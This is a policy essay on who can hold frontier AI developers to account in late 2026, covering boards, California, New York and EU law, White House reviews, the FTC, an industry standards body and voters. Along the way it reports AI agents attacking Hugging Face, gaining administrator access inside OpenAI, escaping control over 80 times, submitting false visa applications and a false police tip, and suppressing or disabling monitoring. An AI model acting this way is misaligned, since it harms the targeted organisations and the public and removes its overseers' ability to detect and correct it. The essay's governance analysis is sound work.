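Haste is a bigger problem for courts than judges' lack of scientific training, which is the most familiar objection. Even a capable judge could learn little about an advanced AI system in ten days. The lack of training is not decisive, because courts can appoint their own experts and demand internal documents containing information that legislators often lack. Most members of parliaments and company boards could not check the technical work either.

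The collider cases failed on jurisdiction, which should be less of an obstacle here. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, and none has CERN's immunity. The parties can still have long disputes about which court should hear a case. A federal judge, for example, returned Florida's suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). More seriously, a Californian order would not bind a developer in China, and it might increase the danger if a less careful rival then built the same system. Someone also has to bring the case. CERN built its collider in public over many years, but an AI company can train a model in secret, so outsiders may not know that it is about to start a dangerous experiment.

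The objection that elected bodies should decide is harder to answer. Voters in one county elect the judges of San Francisco's Superior Court, but a freeze on AI would affect patients, workers and governments around the world. Judge Gillmor thought the collider was a matter for politics, and the case for leaving AI to politics is stronger because much more depends on AI. The government might also argue that a freeze would help China, much as the navy argued that it needed its sonar.

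The best reply is that an appeals court can overturn a mistaken order or a legislature can change the law, just as they could lift a mistaken ban. A temporary order can therefore protect elected bodies' power to decide.

This reply supports Florida's request better than the nonprofits'. An order that stops development until an outside body has checked the safeguards leaves the final decision to someone else, as the German climate ruling did. An open-ended freeze would make the judge decide when, if ever, the technology was safe enough, which would give the judge the same problem as the ten.

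## Who can call AI decision-makers to account today

In its request, Florida assumes that some outside body could check an AI company's safeguards and withhold approval. In late 2026, company boards, state and European regulators, federal officials and a standards body that the companies themselves were planning could all claim part of that job. To hold the ten to account before their vote, a forum would have to learn about the 5%, make them justify it, threaten them with a sanction that mattered, and be able to stop them. The table roughly shows who could do what at the start of December.

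| Forum | Information | Reasons | Sanction | Acting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Whatever executives tell it | Yes | Dismissal, if staff and investors accept it | Yes |
| California | Company reports and subpoenas | Published safety plans | Up to $1 million per violation of its AI law | Only with a court order |
| European Commission | Documents and its own tests | Yes | Up to 3% of yearly turnover | Can keep a model off the European market |
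| White House | Early access to models | In private | None set by law | Only if the company cooperates |
| Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas and testimony | Yes | Orders, then fines for breaking them | Only with a court order |
| Planned standards authority | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Voters | News reports and leaks | From politicians, not executives | Removal of politicians | Only by electing people who will act |

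Most of the powers to act before harm occurs apply when a company releases a model. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models during tests. The committee's decision to let an AI system direct its own development might not involve a release either.

### Boards and shareholders

A board has the most direct power over a chief executive because it can dismiss them. OpenAI's board tried this on 17 November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote. The directors' only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

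Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats.

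The board had full legal power to remove the chief executive, and it might have prevailed if it had been better prepared. It was poorly informed about the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors also never explained their decision in detail, so employees and investors had little reason to side with them.

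A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the dismissal was not about product safety or the pace of development, so nobody knows whether the staff would have backed Altman against directors who said he was about to risk a catastrophe. Employees could also stop a dangerous project by threatening to quit together. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026, with Audrey Tang) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

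Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, although it held only about a quarter of the shares at the time. A safety committee at the foundation can halt the release of a model. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the binding agreement that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, signed when he cleared the new structure included a commitment to such a committee. But the boards of the foundation and the business had almost the same members at first, so the foundation was largely supervising itself.

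In 2023, Anthropic announced a trust whose trustees own no shares in the company and have the right to choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026.

At the other main American developers, founders control the shareholder vote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Other shareholders can complain or sell their shares, but they can't remove a founder who outvotes them.

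### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

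California's SB 53 requires a company to disclose how it judges risk but sets no limit on the risk itself. A company whose plan allowed a 5% chance of permanent loss of control could publish that figure and go ahead without breaking the law. Incident reporting is also limited mostly to cases in which somebody is hurt. Companies must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but they may not have to report an attack on another company's computers.

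New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

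The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. Since August 2025, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. However, the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover an experiment in a Californian laboratory.

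In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. The table compares this with the largest fines.

| Law | Largest fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days, at a steady level of revenue |

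The European fine is much smaller relative to current revenue for a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate for all of 2025, a 3% fine would be $168 million, which is less than a day's revenue in late 2026.

These fines would deter few companies with much to gain from breaking the law. If a new model would increase Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, releasing it a week early by skipping tests would bring in about $130 million, 130 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. A company might still obey the law to avoid bad publicity, or because a violation would help people suing it for something else.

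The state laws could also disappear. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering whether it could override them. California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in objecting to the FCC's inquiry (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). A federal law would improve accountability if it replaced the state laws with stricter rules, but if it only cancelled them, it would remove a forum for holding AI decision-makers to account.

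### Federal approvals without a statute

The White House has the best chance of seeing a model before the public does. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. An executive order followed in early June. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) explains that companies can voluntarily submit models for federal review up to 30 days before release. The arrangement otherwise closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era one that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

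The administration says it finished the framework for these reviews on 1 August. Three days later, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), officials met at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to try to clear up confusion about the rules. The public has not seen the rules. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for the text, the list of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress.

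That is the plaintiff's account. The reviews are voluntary, but few companies would want to defy a government that buys their products and has threatened them with prosecution. The reviews therefore work as a prior constraint, as the committee's case requires. They do little for accountability, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved a model on good evidence or as a favour. Officials may have good reason to keep their test questions secret, since hackers could learn from them, but that does not justify secrecy about the legal basis for the reviews.

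The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a firmer legal basis. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents about security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). It also plans to make senior executives testify. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

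The FTC examines whether companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, so a company that had honestly described a 5% risk might have little to fear. Its sanctions are also slow, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It must first obtain an order, and can then fine the company for breaking it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

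Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. Austin points out that he is therefore investigating companies while helping to manage the government's relationship with them. What he learns in one job could help him do the other better. But if he treated a company leniently, outsiders could not tell whether he did so because of the evidence or for political reasons.

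### Standards that the companies set

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

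1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

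Unlike most of the laws, the accord covers training as well as release, but it creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". If the auditor finds a serious fault and the company ignores it, the last resort is the company's own board. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the board.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the others on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

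*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, describes more of the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or how membership would work. They did not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models at first. Possible leaders included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

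The companies say they are modeling the AI authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Austin objects that the AI authority would have no such agency behind it. A developer that disliked the authority's findings could presumably leave.

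Outside evaluators may soon know more than any regulator about what AI companies are doing. On 12 September Amodei promised independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, much like an employee's, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours. Evaluators with that access could see a dangerous experiment while a company was still planning it. But Landemore and Tang point out that the companies would appoint the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so rivals and foreign governments would have little reason to trust the results. They propose a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, as an observer whose reports everyone could believe.

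### The case for voluntary rules

The Trump administration originally cited competition with China to justify its hands-off AI policy. Its July 2025 action plan described a race for global dominance in AI, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that officials thought this policy was the best way to win. Even after the Hugging Face attack, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

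Voluntary rules are also quick to adopt and change. Six companies adopted the accord in an afternoon and can revise it as fast if it works badly, whereas New York's law will take effect more than 18 months after legislators first passed it. The signatories accept that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later, so the accord could test rules that Congress would otherwise have to invent.

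Company leaders also say they need public trust. Huang told the White House meeting, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also stressed that people must be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Developers also understand their systems better than officials do, which was one of Shavell's reasons for not relying on regulation alone.

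These are good arguments for letting companies choose their own precautions, but weaker ones for having no penalty when a company breaks its commitments. Shavell wanted well-informed companies to face liability, and a duty to report break-ins would hardly slow companies down in a race with China. A voluntary rule also does nothing to restrain the least careful developer, who may not agree to it.

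Not all of the companies want voluntary rules. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

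### What followed the break-ins of 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested these arrangements, because every forum still existed afterwards and the companies responsible were known. OpenAI published a technical report and an independent one, told the organisations affected, and strengthened its safeguards. Basu reports that it also put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Yet in the same week it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which suggests that any punishment from investors for the attacks was mild.

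California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, four days after the nonprofits brought their case against five companies there. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

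That admission shows that a state can get information the public lacks. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and that he was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had found (Boone, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

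Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. Courts can count violations differently when a company has misled the public. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and ordered it to pay $344 million, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million. An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the money, because it could apply to testing.

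Incidents involving Anthropic's models show how much the government depends on AI companies to report themselves. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 false visa applications in August and one in May. The department had processed none of them, but it did not know that an AI model had submitted them until Anthropic told it. Police in Philadelphia said another false submission from an Anthropic model was a tip about a murder.

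The Super Intelligence Force responded that reporting and correcting such incidents was "not optional", but it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

By early December there were no reports of a court or regulator fining a company or prosecuting an executive over the break-ins. Investigations take time, so either could still happen. American computer crime law is also an obstacle, because it mainly punishes people who intend to enter a system without permission, and it would be hard to prove that an OpenAI executive intended an attack the company did not know about. Hawley and Murphy's proposal for criminal liability is meant to close this gap.

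### Voters

American voters want more control over AI than they have. Austin cites one poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and another in which 86% would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Politicians would expect to lose votes if they ignored views this widespread on taxes or pensions.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 let voters replace the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. But voters also weigh prices, immigration and other issues when choosing a member of Congress, so the results are a poor measure of their views on AI. The industry also spent heavily to influence the result. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised about $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing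 group.

The new Congress meets in January 2027. To pass a law, it will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump was not on the ballot and, like the governors in their last permitted term, cannot run again. Voters cannot choose another president until November 2028.

### Forums that will not act and forums that cannot

Low fines, secret reviews and voluntary promises result from a lack of political will. Congress could require a licence for every large training run, New York could restore the prohibition that Hochul removed, and the police could enter a data centre and switch it off. A large majority of legislators could stop the ten in December 2026 if they wanted to, but even a unanimous Congress could not do so after a permanent loss of control.

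People can correct a forum's unwillingness to act as long as the forum exists, and public anger after a bad accident often speeds this up. But a legislature that plans to act next year will be too late if the committee votes this year. The employees quoted in Bonta's complaint warn of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Greater determination may not get investigators the information they need. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how AI lets people act with little effort, while each investigation still needs somebody's time and attention. It suggests asking which checks would grow if the use of a system grew a hundredfold. If one investigator needed a week for each loss of control, the 80 that OpenAI admitted would take about a year and a half, and 8,000 would take more than 150 years. California could hire more investigators.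 It could also give them AI systems to help, but they would then depend on the technology they were investigating.

Bonta also noted that in October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A prosecutor can force a company to hand over its records, but can't obtain records that were never made because agents interfered with the monitoring.
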